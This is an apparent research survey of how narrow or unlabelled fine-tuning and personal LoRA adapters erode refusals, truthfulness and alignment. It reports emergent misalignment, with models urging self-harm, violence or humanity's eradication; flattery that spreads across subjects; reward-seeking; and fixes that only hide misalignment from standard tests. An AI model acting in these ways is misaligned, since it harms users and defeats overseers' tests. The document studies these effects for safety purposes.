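On the rough index above, these runs moved the adapters further than any of the runs by Antonelli and colleagues, so a large update doesn't always weaken refusals. The conversations differed too, since a model that has just refused eleven times has those refusals in its context. Feng and colleagues also trained on harmless text during conversations in which the user pressed for a harmful answer. Compliance changed by −11 to +10 points, with no consistent direction across models.

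Plain-prompt training can therefore weaken refusals substantially, but it doesn't do so reliably. None of these tests covers a leading model of late 2026.

### Majority votes on mathematics and everyday instructions

Khattar and colleagues studied majority-vote training in five Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. Each run had 250 steps, with eight prompts per step, 64 votes per prompt, and no penalty for drifting from the original model. The training questions came from AMC, the mathematics competition that Zuo and colleagues also used.

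Updates on mathematics alone hardly changed harmful compliance. Khattar and colleagues made 15 comparisons across three collections of prompts written to get around refusals. In 14 of them, the rate changed by between −6 and +2 percentage points. In the other, Llama-3B's rate fell from 35% to 5%. Its rate barely changed on the other two collections, so the model had not become more cautious in general. Khattar and colleagues do not explain the drop.

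They then added 50 ordinary instruction-following prompts to the mathematics, and harmful compliance rose in all five models:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | 27% | 38% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 22% | 25% |
| Llama-1B | 9% | 22% |
| Llama-3B | 4% | 20% |
| Llama-8B | 1% | 3% |

This result matters more for everyday use than the one for mathematics, because most people ask an assistant to write, summarize and explain things. Khattar and colleagues suggest that the reward made the model more willing to follow instructions in general, including harmful ones. That explanation fits the direction of the change, but they did not test it separately. Their software labels any answer that isn't a number by its last token, so the vote rewarded answers that ended alike, whether or not they followed the instruction well. They also don't describe a check for broken output like the one Antonelli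 and colleagues used.

Longer runs on reasoning tasks have done more damage. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) trained three small models for 500 steps with two methods that need no human labels. With one method, the refusal rate on 520 harmful requests fell from 99% to 70% for Qwen3-4B, from 99% to 75% for Gemma-2-2B, and from 96% to 72% for Llama-3.2-1B. The other method gave similar results, and most of the loss came in the first 200 steps. In an earlier study, *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), four models were trained on tasks they had generated themselves, and their share of safe responses fell by 3 to 12 points on three general tests. The two coding models also refused about a third of risky coding requests before training and at most 5% afterwards.

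These results seem to conflict with the mathematics-only runs. One likely reason is length, since 500 steps of 32 prompts make 16,000 prompts, eight times as many as Khattar and colleagues used. The measures also differ. A model that answers a harmful request with irrelevant reasoning has stopped refusing, but it hasn't provided anything harmful. Training on mathematics evidently doesn't guarantee safety, though a short run may have little effect.

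### How a vote amplifies a habit

Khattar and colleagues also mixed harmful requests into the mathematics, without saying how the model should respond. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the models complied less often with similar requests afterwards. Qwen-1.5B's compliance rate, for example, fell from 36% to 2% on one collection. If a model usually refuses, its majority answer will usually be a refusal. The software then rewards only the refusals, so they become more common and win the next vote by a larger margin. Khattar and colleagues call this safety amplification, and they expect the reverse where harmful answers dominate.

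The paper's results only partly support that second half. In three comparisons, the model complied with most requests at the start. Compliance then rose from 82% to 94% in one, fell from 90% to 88% in another, and fell from 74% to 0% in the third, which used Qwen-0.5B.

The likely reason is that the software doesn't count "refuse" against "comply". It counts labels, and refusals tend to end in the same few stock phrases, while harmful answers end in many different ways. Suppose a model refuses a request 40% of the time and complies 60% of the time. If every compliant answer had the same label, compliance would win the vote. With the update rule and step size from the earlier three-answer example, the logits would change by

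- compliance: 0.6 × (1 − 0.6) = +0.24
- refusal: 0.4 × (0 − 0.6) = −0.24

and refusals would fall from 40% to 29%. Now suppose the compliant answers are spread evenly over 20 endings, so each has only 3% of the votes. Refusal wins with 40%:

- refusal: 0.4 × (1 − 0.4) = +0.24
- each compliant ending: 0.03 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.012

Refusals rise to 46%, although the model complied more often than it refused. Refusals are also similar across requests, which probably contributes to the rise. An apology for not helping with a bomb reads much like one for not helping with a fraud, so updates on the two reinforce each other, whereas the harmful answers have little in common.

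Another experiment supports the view that the vote on these requests causes the change. Khattar and colleagues gave no reward when the majority label wasn't a number, which effectively removed the harmful requests from training. Qwen-0.5B then showed no increase in refusals. So a few lines of code that extract an answer from text can affect whether a run makes a model more or less cautious. Someone who changed those lines to improve mathematics scores would have no reason to expect refusals to change.

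Chance can affect which answer wins when two start with similar probabilities. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed majority-vote training on multiple-choice questions. In one simulation, the answer that began in second place won 30% of the runs, purely because of which answers came up in the first few votes. Shared weights can also affect the result, because lowering the probability of less common answers also lowers that of whichever leading answer depends more on the same weights. In real training, among the sets of questions that continued for 300 steps, an answer reached a probability of 95% on 1,792 questions and stayed ahead on all of them.

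Those were questions with single-token answers, not harmful requests. If refusals behave similarly, two runs from the same shared model could develop opposite habits for a request that the model initially refuses about half the time. A small change in the prompt or the random seed could determine which habit each run develops.

### Lost accuracy in mathematics

The increase in refusals came with lower scores on AMC problems. In all 15 comparisons with harmful requests in the mix, the models scored 1.5 to 14 percentage points lower than after training on mathematics alone. Llama-8B rose from 6.5% to 14% with mathematics alone, but fell to 0% with one collection of harmful requests added. Ordinary instructions also lowered scores. Llama-3B rose from 22% to 31.5% with mathematics alone, but fell to 16.9% with the 50 instruction prompts.

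A possible explanation appears in the training logs. Llama-1B often wrote that a question was "a classic problem" with the answer 0, whatever the question. Llama-8B began many solutions with nearly the same empty phrase. A stock answer is easy to agree on because it is easy to repeat, so the vote can reward it for the same reason it rewards a stock refusal.

Some of the smaller losses may not be real. AMC has about 83 problems in this set-up, so one problem is worth more than a percentage point. Khattar and colleagues extended the mixed runs to 350 steps to make up for the added prompts, but by simple proportion these runs still included about 12% less mathematics than the original runs. They also report Llama-8B's score after training on mathematics alone as 14% in one comparison and 11% in another. These effects are too small to explain the fall to 0%.

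Majority-vote training can make a model worse at some problems even when its average score rises. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual mathematics problems through training in three models. The models could already solve 44.5% of the problems, and training mainly made those answers more consistent. They learned to solve only 0.7% that they previously could not, and got worse at 21.6%. In Llama-3.2-3B, the average score on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, yet Lin and colleagues classed more than half of the problems as degraded. On problems that ended badly, the correct answer won the vote about 58% of the time early in training and almost never by the final third.

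Later training rarely repaired these losses, because an answer that no longer appears among the attempts can't earn a reward. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) describes this as a feedback loop in which each update leaves fewer answers for the next one. The losses were smaller in stronger models. Qwen3-4B, which already solved most of MATH-500, got worse on only 0.8% of the problems.

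### Weaker refusals and new goals

Antonelli, Khattar and Feng and their colleagues all found that deliberately hostile training data can raise compliance far more than any of these accidental effects. Researchers usually measure both the deliberate and accidental effects by the harmful-compliance rate, which can rise without the model gaining new goals.

Several results fit a weakened habit of refusing better than a harmful goal. Antonelli and colleagues also sent their models 100 harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones. Before any update, the seven models wrongly refused an average of 14.6% of these requests. Training on the plain prompt with LoRA lowered this to between 9.7% and 13.7%, depending on the number of steps. Llama 3 8B most clearly became readier to answer in general. After two steps, its refusals of harmless requests dropped from 30% to 10%, while the share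 of harmful requests it fulfilled at least once in ten tries rose from 0% to 24%. Qwen2.5-7B was an exception. After one step, it refused harmless requests slightly more often and fulfilled far more harmful ones, which looks like a poorer ability to tell the two apart.

The direction of the change is also hard to reconcile with a newly acquired goal of causing harm. Harmful compliance rose in some models and fell in others under the same procedure, and with majority voting it could depend on how answers happened to end. Such a goal should have more consistent effects, and it should affect behaviour even when nobody has asked for anything harmful. None of these studies looked for such behaviour. They did not give the adapted models long tasks with opportunities for sabotage, or compare what the models did when they appeared to be observed and unobserved. The results therefore provide almost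 no evidence for or against scheming.

A safeguard can weaken even when a run is working as intended. When ordinary instructions were mixed in, four of the five models were still at least as good at mathematics after training as before, but all five complied with harmful requests more often. A provider that checked only whether the models had got worse at mathematics would have approved those four.

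## When narrow training data changes broad behaviour

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The trained model then gave harmful answers to some questions unrelated to programming. For example, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, and argued for eradicating humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*). Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of flawed examples. The rate of such behaviour was 20% on eight questions the researchers picked afterwards for their interesting results, but 6%, a better estimate, on 48 questions fixed in advance (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*).

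Researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and examples of cheating on harmless tasks. Some of the data that cause it look innocent, such as a set of unpopular tastes that includes a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers from a chemistry forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but even the most upvoted ones caused some.

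This matters for personal adapters because their training data are narrow by design. An adapter might be trained on one person's film tags, emails or reactions, which no developer has chosen. A user with odd taste in music could supply something quite like the recorder example. Each user also supplies little data, and *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) suggests that this makes per-user preference signals noisy and hard to estimate. But most people's histories are much more mixed than the data in these experiments, where nearly every answer has the same flaw.

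### Thirteen models trained on insecure code

To find out how common the effect is, Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o and 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion weights, on 5,400 examples of insecure code. For each open model, they trained a rank-32 LoRA adapter on one pass through the examples in batches of 128, or about 40 steps. They trained another copy of each model on secure code to subtract the effects of training on code in general. They used two random seeds for nearly all the open models.

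To measure broad behaviour, the researchers had the models complete 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception, power and violence. Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10, with 10 for fully aligned. One unfinished sentence was about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that the speaker would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code it described tracking the person down with a gun.

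GPT-4o scored 2.38 points lower after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. Only two of the 12 open models had a statistically significant drop on both seeds, and three more had one on a single seed. For these five models, the table shows the last checkpoint before the insecure-code model became significantly worse than its secure-code counterpart. The percentages show how much of the insecure-coding skill the model had learned by then.

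| Model | Weights | Drop, first seed | Drop, second seed | Last safe step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 | 8 (93.3%) and 8 (100%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 | 24 (96.6%) and 12 (75.1%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99, not significant | 2.06 | 28 (87.2%), second seed |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34, not significant | 2.29 | 36 (98.5%), second seed |
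| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34, not significant | 1.00 | 32 (100%), second seed |

Results differ between seeds, but the significance threshold makes the difference look larger than it is. Llama-3.1-70B's first run narrowly missed the threshold, with a *p*-value of 0.051 against a limit of 0.05, but its second run still did about twice as much damage on the same data.

GPT-4o's broad behaviour was worse after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, but its refusals hardly differed. On a set of harmful requests, it refused 98.1% of the time after insecure code, compared with 99.0% after secure code. Its accuracy on a deception test was 26.9% after insecure code, compared with 50.0% after secure code, and its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods, was 63.5%, compared with 83.0%. A provider that tested its adapters only for refusals would probably miss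 this change in broad behaviour. Unlabelled updates, by contrast, can weaken refusals without any sign of new aims.

Emergent misalignment is therefore good evidence that a short, narrow run can produce a broad disposition that nobody intended. It is much weaker evidence about scheming. The models stated violent or power-seeking wishes when asked, whereas a scheming model would have reason to hide such wishes to keep developers' trust. Training also rewarded the models for matching the flawed code, so they did not need to behave well to pass. The tests did not check whether any of the models would pursue a plan over time or hide one.

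### How far early stopping helps

In five of the seven affected runs, Schreiber and Goldstein could have stopped training before the harm appeared and kept at least 90% of the coding skill. On average, a model had learned 93% of the skill by the last step before the harm appeared. They conclude that the harm comes mostly from training that continues after the model has learned the task.

That is encouraging for adaptation runs, which are often short. But DeepSeek-V3.1, the model with the largest drop, was safe only up to step 8, after about 1,000 examples. "Safe" here means only that a test of 720 completions found no significant difference. Someone has to run that test on several saved versions of each adapter, and must know what kind of harm to look for.

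The step counts are hard to translate to personal adapters. A film-tag run also takes about 40 steps, but each step covers only a handful of examples instead of 128, so the run is much smaller. However, it goes through the same few dozen films two or three times, so it may well continue after the model has learned the user's habits.

Early stopping worked less well when the flawed data were closer to the harm being measured. Schreiber and Goldstein also trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became misaligned on the sentence test. Misalignment appeared after 39% of the training on average, and no model could keep 90% of the task skill without becoming misaligned. A personal adapter trained on a reckless investor's messages might resemble this case more than the insecure-code case.

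Truthfulness followed a different pattern. In the insecure-code experiment, models became less truthful in 13 runs, and early stopping could have prevented this in 11 of them. In one run, Llama-3.1-70B became less truthful before it had learned any of the coding skill, but with the other seed it stayed truthful until it had learned 93% of the skill. Only five of the 15 runs with either problem had both, so a test for one would often have missed the other.

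Fine-tuning on ordinary data can also make models less safe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), LoRA training on verifiable tasks generally reduced safety during the first two passes through the data, and safety then improved. Stopping after the second pass would have left some models near their least safe point.

When no one can save intermediate versions of the model, a lower learning rate can reduce misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o at 3% of the default learning rate, which kept 97.7% of the task skill and removed 76.5% of the misalignment.

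Model size is also a concern because providers want to build personal adapters on strong shared models. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between size and the drop in alignment for insecure code, and 0.90 for medical advice. They caution that a few very large models may account for the insecure-code correlation. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship in eight open models, and the most affected model had 14 billion weights. But their largest model had 70 billion weights, so they could not test whether susceptibility increases in models with more than 200 billion, the range where Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent effects.

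The two newest models that Domingues and colleagues tested, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least affected. Newer models may be more robust. But Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and LoRA left part of it untouched, so a different kind of adapter might have changed it more.

### A harmful character or ordinary generalization?

Researchers disagree about why narrow data have such broad effects. A language model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text. One explanation is that training on insecure code makes the model act more like a malicious or sarcastic character, because such code fits that character better than a competent assistant. Costa and Vicente (2026) describe this explanation in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* and propose that the model's handling of characters in general also breaks down.

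The best evidence for this explanation comes from experiments on the models' internal features, which are recurring patterns of activity. Researchers at OpenAI found a feature that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it increases misalignment, and suppressing it reduces misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) extends this work to four open models. Strengthening one feature in an ordinary model produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, compared with 35% after the harmful fine-tuning itself. Changing a feature in a misaligned model could reduce its rate of misaligned answers to about 1%. These experiments show that the features can control the behaviour and are not merely correlated with it.

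Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that a general evil character is the wrong picture. They think the models generalize from their training data in the ordinary way, so the effect should be strongest on prompts that resemble those data. To test this, they recorded the internal activations of models before any harmful training and averaged them over the training prompts. They then measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that average:

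distance = 1 − cos(*test prompt*, *average training prompt*)

The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction, so similar prompts have a distance near 0. After the harmful training, a judge model rated the answers for harmfulness. Closer prompts got more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before training, the correlation was −0.07. Li and colleagues averaged the ratings in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer with the strongest correlation, so the relationship would look weaker for single prompts.

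The form of the data also mattered. They rewrote medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Misalignment was on average 52.5% lower with the code versions than with the advice versions. They also tested the claim that all such models share one internal direction of misalignment. Removing a medical-advice model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing an insecure-code model's direction from the medical-advice model instead raised its misaligned answers to 15.3%.

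Finally, Li and colleagues compared trained models with models that they had only instructed to be evil. Distance from the training data predicted harmful answers well in the trained models but hardly at all, on average, in the instructed ones. Results for the instructed models varied widely, however. In Olmo, one of the four models, the correlation was −0.66 under the evil instruction and −0.65 after training, so the two were indistinguishable by this measure. In Gemma, the correlation under the evil instruction had the opposite sign.

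These findings are evidence against the idea that a character takes over equally on all prompts. They don't rule out character features that become active mainly on prompts close to the training data, and the two accounts may describe the same process at different levels. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause still contested, partly because the evidence for each account comes from different models and data.

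On either account, a short training run draws on what the shared model already contains. In the persona account, the harmful character comes from the original training text, and in the data account, the similarities between prompts are already present in the shared model's activations. Zhang and colleagues also found that activations from before the harmful training explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions in later alignment scores.

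If Li and colleagues are right, an adapter trained on one user's flawed history would be most likely to cause harm on subjects close to that history, which are probably the ones the user asks about most. A general safety test with questions about distant subjects could miss this harm. If a general character is responsible instead, a small set of standard questions would be more likely to reveal the problem.

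### Measuring and predicting the spread

A single misalignment score can hide a good deal. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, flattery and discrimination. They left out test questions from the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour, they expressed the change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

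Δ = (*r*′ − *r*)/(1 − *r*)

Here *r* is the rate before training and *r*′ the rate after it. If deceptive answers rise from 60% to 80%, Δ is 0.5. Among pairs of trained models with identical scores on Betley's eight questions, the usual measure, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a score of zero on those questions but raised discrimination by 0.18. Each combination had only one seed, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

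Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, looked for a rule connecting a habit's strength in its training subject with its strength elsewhere. They trained five models, of 7 to 14 billion weights, to give unsafe advice or to flatter. For each pair of subjects, the results lay close to one line:

Φ⁻¹(*p*ₒᵤₜ) ≈ *α* + *β*Φ⁻¹(*p*ᵢₙ)

*p*ᵢₙ is the share of answers that show the habit in the training subject, and *p*ₒᵤₜ is the share in another subject. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Training for longer, changing the step size or changing the LoRA rank mostly moved a model along the same line. When a habit spread less, it was mainly because the model had learned it less well. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that misalignment grew as the training loss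 fell, and that different learning schedules did not meaningfully change this.

This seems to conflict with early stopping, which kept most of the skill and avoided the harm. Part of the conflict may be a matter of scale. If *α* is −3 and *β* is 0.6, a habit that appears in 93% of answers in the training subject appears in 1.7% of answers elsewhere. If it appears in 99.9% of answers in the training subject, it appears in 12.6% elsewhere. Most of the spread to other subjects can therefore happen during the last few percentage points of learning. Scale is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since one DeepSeek-V3.1 run had learned 100% of the coding skill at its last safe step.

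The most worrying result here for personal assistants is that flattery spread almost completely from one subject to another. A model trained to flatter people about legal questions flattered them about as often on finance, security and sport, whichever layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained. Unsafe advice spread only partly, and less when they updated only the later layers. The line also predicted flattery well in models left out of the calculation. If a user's reactions trained her adapter to flatter her about her writing, it might soon flatter her about her investments too.

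### What is known about personal adapters

The experiments so far used data that researchers had chosen for its flaws. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros, 2026) comes closer to everyday personalization by training the same adapter repeatedly, with each run continuing from the last. The study used three models with about a billion weights each and trained them on three tasks in turn: classifying central bank statements, answering school science questions and doing arithmetic. Each task had 500 examples, or about 31 steps.

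After every task, they tested the model on all three and on a fixed reference set that it never trained on. On the reference set, they compared the model's probabilities for the next token with those of the original:

*D* = Σ *p*ₙ log(*p*ₙ/*p*₀)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. *p*₀ is the original model's probability for a token, and *p*ₙ is its probability after *n* tasks. *D* is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge.

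Task scores alone were misleading. After the first task, Gemma's accuracy on that task had risen by 33 percentage points, much like the other two models'. But its drift was already 3.0, compared with about 0.5 for the others. After all three tasks, its average accuracy had fallen to 32%, below where it started. Qwen's average accuracy barely changed between the second task (61%) and the third (59%), but its drift jumped from 0.4 to 3.3.

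Drift measures how much a model has changed, not whether it has become worse. The training answers were single letters or numbers, so some of the drift may only reflect the model learning to start every reply that way. Higher drift went with lower accuracy, strongly when the tasks were in their original order (a correlation of −0.85) but only weakly when the order was reversed (−0.29). Paula and colleagues used benchmark tasks instead of real users' data and did not measure honesty, flattery or safety.

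As of December 2026, very few published studies test those qualities in personal adapters. *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) offers one direct observation from the separate adapters it trained for each user as a comparison. After five training passes over each user's history, the adapters fitted the old style so tightly that they stopped responding to instructions for a different one. The researchers therefore left them out of the tests with style instructions. This shows that training on one user's history can make a model less likely to follow that user's instructions, but it gives little evidence of how often that happens.

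Most studies of flattery in personalized assistants put information about the user in the prompt and do not change the weights. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted only inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a false claim. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised the rate by 7 percentage points. Even a conversation with a different person raised it, while long analytical text lowered it slightly. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, also found more flattery and a narrower range of suggestions when 13 models received profiles or memories. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) reports that adding a user's history can make factual answers less accurate, and *OP-Bench* (2026) tests for flattery in assistants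 with memory.

Personal adapters might well have the same problems, but we can't tell from prompt experiments how large they would be. An adapter trained on a user's own writing learns to predict what she would say, so it could repeat her mistaken opinions as its own even if it had no tendency to please her. An adapter trained on her reactions would learn flattery only if she rewarded it.

People differ in how much they reward agreeable answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets of human preferences between pairs of answers. When a user had made an invalid moral claim, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, preferred the more agreeable answer 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study differences in values, participants preferred the more agreeable answer 2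 points less often. A per-user training run depends on one person, who may dislike correction.

In the same study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-weight Llama model with rewards from judges that emphasized values such as supportiveness, chosen because they were likely to favour flattery. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 3 percentage points higher than with judges told to play those values down. The effect was modest even though the run was far longer than most per-user training runs, but a user who reliably rewarded flattery would provide a clearer training signal.

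### Losing control over what a model generalizes

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes a broader argument about models that do most of their learning after release. Before release, a company can choose the training tasks, removing those that cause emergent misalignment and adding examples of the character it wants. After release, the tasks come from whatever job the model is doing, and the model is trained to do that job well.

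Some jobs reward bad habits. People paid by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time, and people in sales often become better at manipulating others. A model that learned from the same incentives could change in similar ways. Developers would struggle to predict these changes because they understand little about how narrow training generalizes. Many jobs also last for weeks, which might favour models that plan for distant results. The post adds that a model could acquire a goal in a limited context, reflect on it, and store a broader version that outlasts the task.

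The experiments on insecure code and medical advice support the first part of this argument well. The step to lasting goals is much more speculative, and a training run on forty film tags is very unlikely to produce such a goal. An assistant that managed one person's business for a year and saved the results of its reflection would be a more plausible case.

The post expresses cautious optimism about *character training*, which teaches a model to keep the values and manner its developers intended. Better methods might make the intended character hard to override, even with a lot of later training. A company could also repeat a small amount of character training every day before releasing the updated model. That would suit a service like Cursor's, where everyone uses one model, but with a million personal adapters the company would have to add the training to each user's run and check that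 it had worked. Domingues and colleagues point to research in which some remedies for emergent misalignment only hid it, so that the model passed standard tests but misbehaved when a particular context appeared.

The other hope is that updates will be *bounded*, so that a model cannot drift arbitrarily far from the version its developers tested. According to the post, changes that people can read, such as notes in a text file, are also preferable, and companies are somewhat unlikely to offer the public models with unlimited and unreadable updates. Competition could change that if such models proved much more capable. A low rank alone would not bound a personal adapter, so its safety would depend on limiting changes in the model's behaviour as well as the adapter's size.

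## Many small runs compared with one central run

A provider with a million users can put its further training into one model that everyone receives, or spread it over a million personal adapters. Assume for now that every run of either kind has a one-in-a-million chance of producing some bad disposition, and that the personal runs fail independently of one another. The expected number of users with a bad model is then the same:

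- personal adapters: 1,000,000 runs × 0.000001 × 1 user per run = 1 user
- central model: 1 run × 0.000001 × 1,000,000 users per run = 1 user

The chance that anyone gets a bad model is very different. For *N* independent runs that each fail with probability *p*, it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* ≈ 1 − *e*^(−*Np*)

With a million runs, the chance of at least one bad adapter is 63%. The chance of none is 37%, of exactly one 37%, of two 18%, and of more than two 8%. The central run has only a one-in-a-million chance of failing, but if it fails, all million users get the bad model.

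Runs also add up over time. A service that retrained every adapter weekly would do 52 million runs a year, and about 52 of them would go wrong. With test-time training, a million users who each asked 20 questions a day would trigger 20 million runs a day. About 20 of those would go wrong, and each failure would last for one answer.

### Are the chances equal?

A central run and a personal run probably don't have the same chance of going wrong. A central run is far longer, and in the insecure-code experiments by Schreiber and Goldstein, misalignment appeared only after a model had learned most of the task. Central training is also more varied, which favours reward-seeking in the toy model from *Physics of RL*. But even in a narrow run with a single environment, reward-seeking can win in that toy model if thinking about the grader works better from the start than simply learning the task, or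 if the model being trained improves at it fast enough.

Reward-seeking grew during the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, but it may not grow in every central run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

The risk to users is the chance that a training run goes wrong and testing misses it. If a central run goes wrong 1 time in 1,000 and tests catch 99.9% of bad results, the chance of releasing a bad model is one in a million. If the tests catch only 90%, the chance is one in 10,000, and the expected number of affected users, out of a million, rises from 1 to 100. If an adapter isn't tested, the risk to its user is the full chance that its training went wrong.

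Luck also affects short runs more, although most of them never produce a given rare behaviour and so can't reward it. If a behaviour turns up in 1 of 100,000 attempts, a run of 200 attempts has only a 0.2% chance of containing it. But among a million such runs, about 2,000 would contain it. In each of those it would be one attempt out of 200, and a single lucky reward could noticeably reinforce it. A central run with the same total of 200 million attempts would also contain the behaviour about 2,000 times, but the lucky and unlucky rewards would largely cancel out. One rewarded attempt would rarely establish a habit, so the chance that a personal run picks up the behaviour through luck is higher but still small.

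Personal adapters also don't replace central training. Somebody still has to train the shared model, and every adapter inherits its faults. If the shared model has a chance *c* of being bad and each adapter run has a chance *a* of adding a fault of its own, a user's total chance is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*a* ≈ *c* + *a*

when both are small. A provider can lower this total by moving training from the shared model to the adapters only if *c* falls by more than *a* rises.

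The probability that a run produces a disposition also depends on the disposition. One in a million may be much too high for scheming, unless the shared model already has most of what scheming requires, but it is much too low for weakened refusals because several small experiments have already produced them by accident.

### Failures with a common cause

Independence is an even more doubtful assumption, because all the adapters start from one shared model and the same software trains them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the shared model has a flaw that makes each run fail 1 time in 10,000, and that no run fails without the flaw. The average chance per run is still 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million. But the chance of any bad adapter is now

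0.01 × (1 − *e*^(−100)) ≈ 1%

If the flaw exists, some failures are practically certain, and about 100 of them come together.

Very little dependence is enough for this. In the example, the correlation between the outcomes of any two runs is about 0.0001, too small to notice by comparing adapters in pairs. A rarer and more severe flaw makes the personal runs behave even more like a central one. If the flaw has a 1 in 100,000 chance of existing but ruins one run in ten, the average failure rate per run is again one in a million, but 100,000 bad adapters appear at once when the flaw exists. If it ruins every run, the result is the same as for a bad central model.

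Dependence also changes what a provider should conclude from finding one bad adapter. If failures are independent, it should still expect only about one other. If the flaw is the only possible cause, it should expect about 100 others. If both causes are possible and contribute equally on average, a bad adapter found in a random check is about equally likely to come from either, so the provider should expect about 50 others, which would justify a search.

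The training recipe can be a much stronger common cause than the flaw in this example. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) tested adapters trained on harmless data from specialist fields such as medicine and law. Across seven shared models, the harmful-compliance rate with such an adapter was 69.8%, compared with 1.4% when the training data also included safety examples. A service's single decision to leave out those examples would affect every adapter it trains. The adapters still needed different repairs, because making a medical adapter safe takes a different change to the weights than making a legal one safe.

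A related problem, called *algorithmic monoculture*, arises when many decision-makers rely on the same model. The model's errors are then perfectly correlated across all of them, a point *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) credits to Kleinberg and Raghavan. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that even models from different providers choose identical wrong answers more often than chance would predict, so the number of models can overstate their diversity. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines a shared developer and a shared base architecture as possible sources of such similarity. Copies of one model with different personal adapters share both, along with nearly all their weights.

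### Voting with 198 adapters

The best measurement of how independently adapters err comes from *On the Scaling of PEFT*. Mind Lab trained about 200 LoRA adapters on Qwen3-30B with the same reinforcement learning recipe and mathematics problems. The adapters differed only in the order of their training data and in which parts were masked. Mind Lab then had them answer the 2024 AIME competition problems and took a majority vote among *k* adapters, averaging over 30 random selections for each *k*. For comparison, it also took votes among repeated answers from a single model.

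| Voters | Accuracy with different adapters |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36.4% |
| 10 | 42.7% |
| 100 | 46.3% |
| 198 | 48.7% |

Repeated answers from one model reached at most 43.8%, with 24 votes, and then levelled off at about 43.3%. The different adapters kept improving roughly in line with

accuracy ≈ 0.386 + 0.0172 ln(*k*)

so each doubling of the number of adapters added about 1.2 percentage points. If the adapters had differed only by chance in how they worded each answer, voting among them should have levelled off as it did for one model. The continued rise suggests that they make partly different mistakes, although they differ only in the details of their training.

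The advantage over repeated answers is only 5.3 percentage points, which is fewer than two of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. The 30 selections at *k* = 198 also contain almost the same adapters, so together they are little better than one measurement.

The adapters' errors are also far from independent. If every adapter had a 36% chance of solving each problem and the wrong answers were scattered, the right answer would get about 71 of 198 votes and almost always win. But the vote was right less than half the time, so many of the adapters must fail on the same problems.

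*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions against reading too much into that kind of agreement. Two models that are each right 36% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 54% of problems if their results were independent. If both solve the easy problems and fail the hard ones, they will agree more often than that without influencing each other or sharing a flaw. For a provider, however, difficulty is a common cause of failure, because many adapters may mishandle the same kind of request at once if it is hard for the shared model to handle safely.

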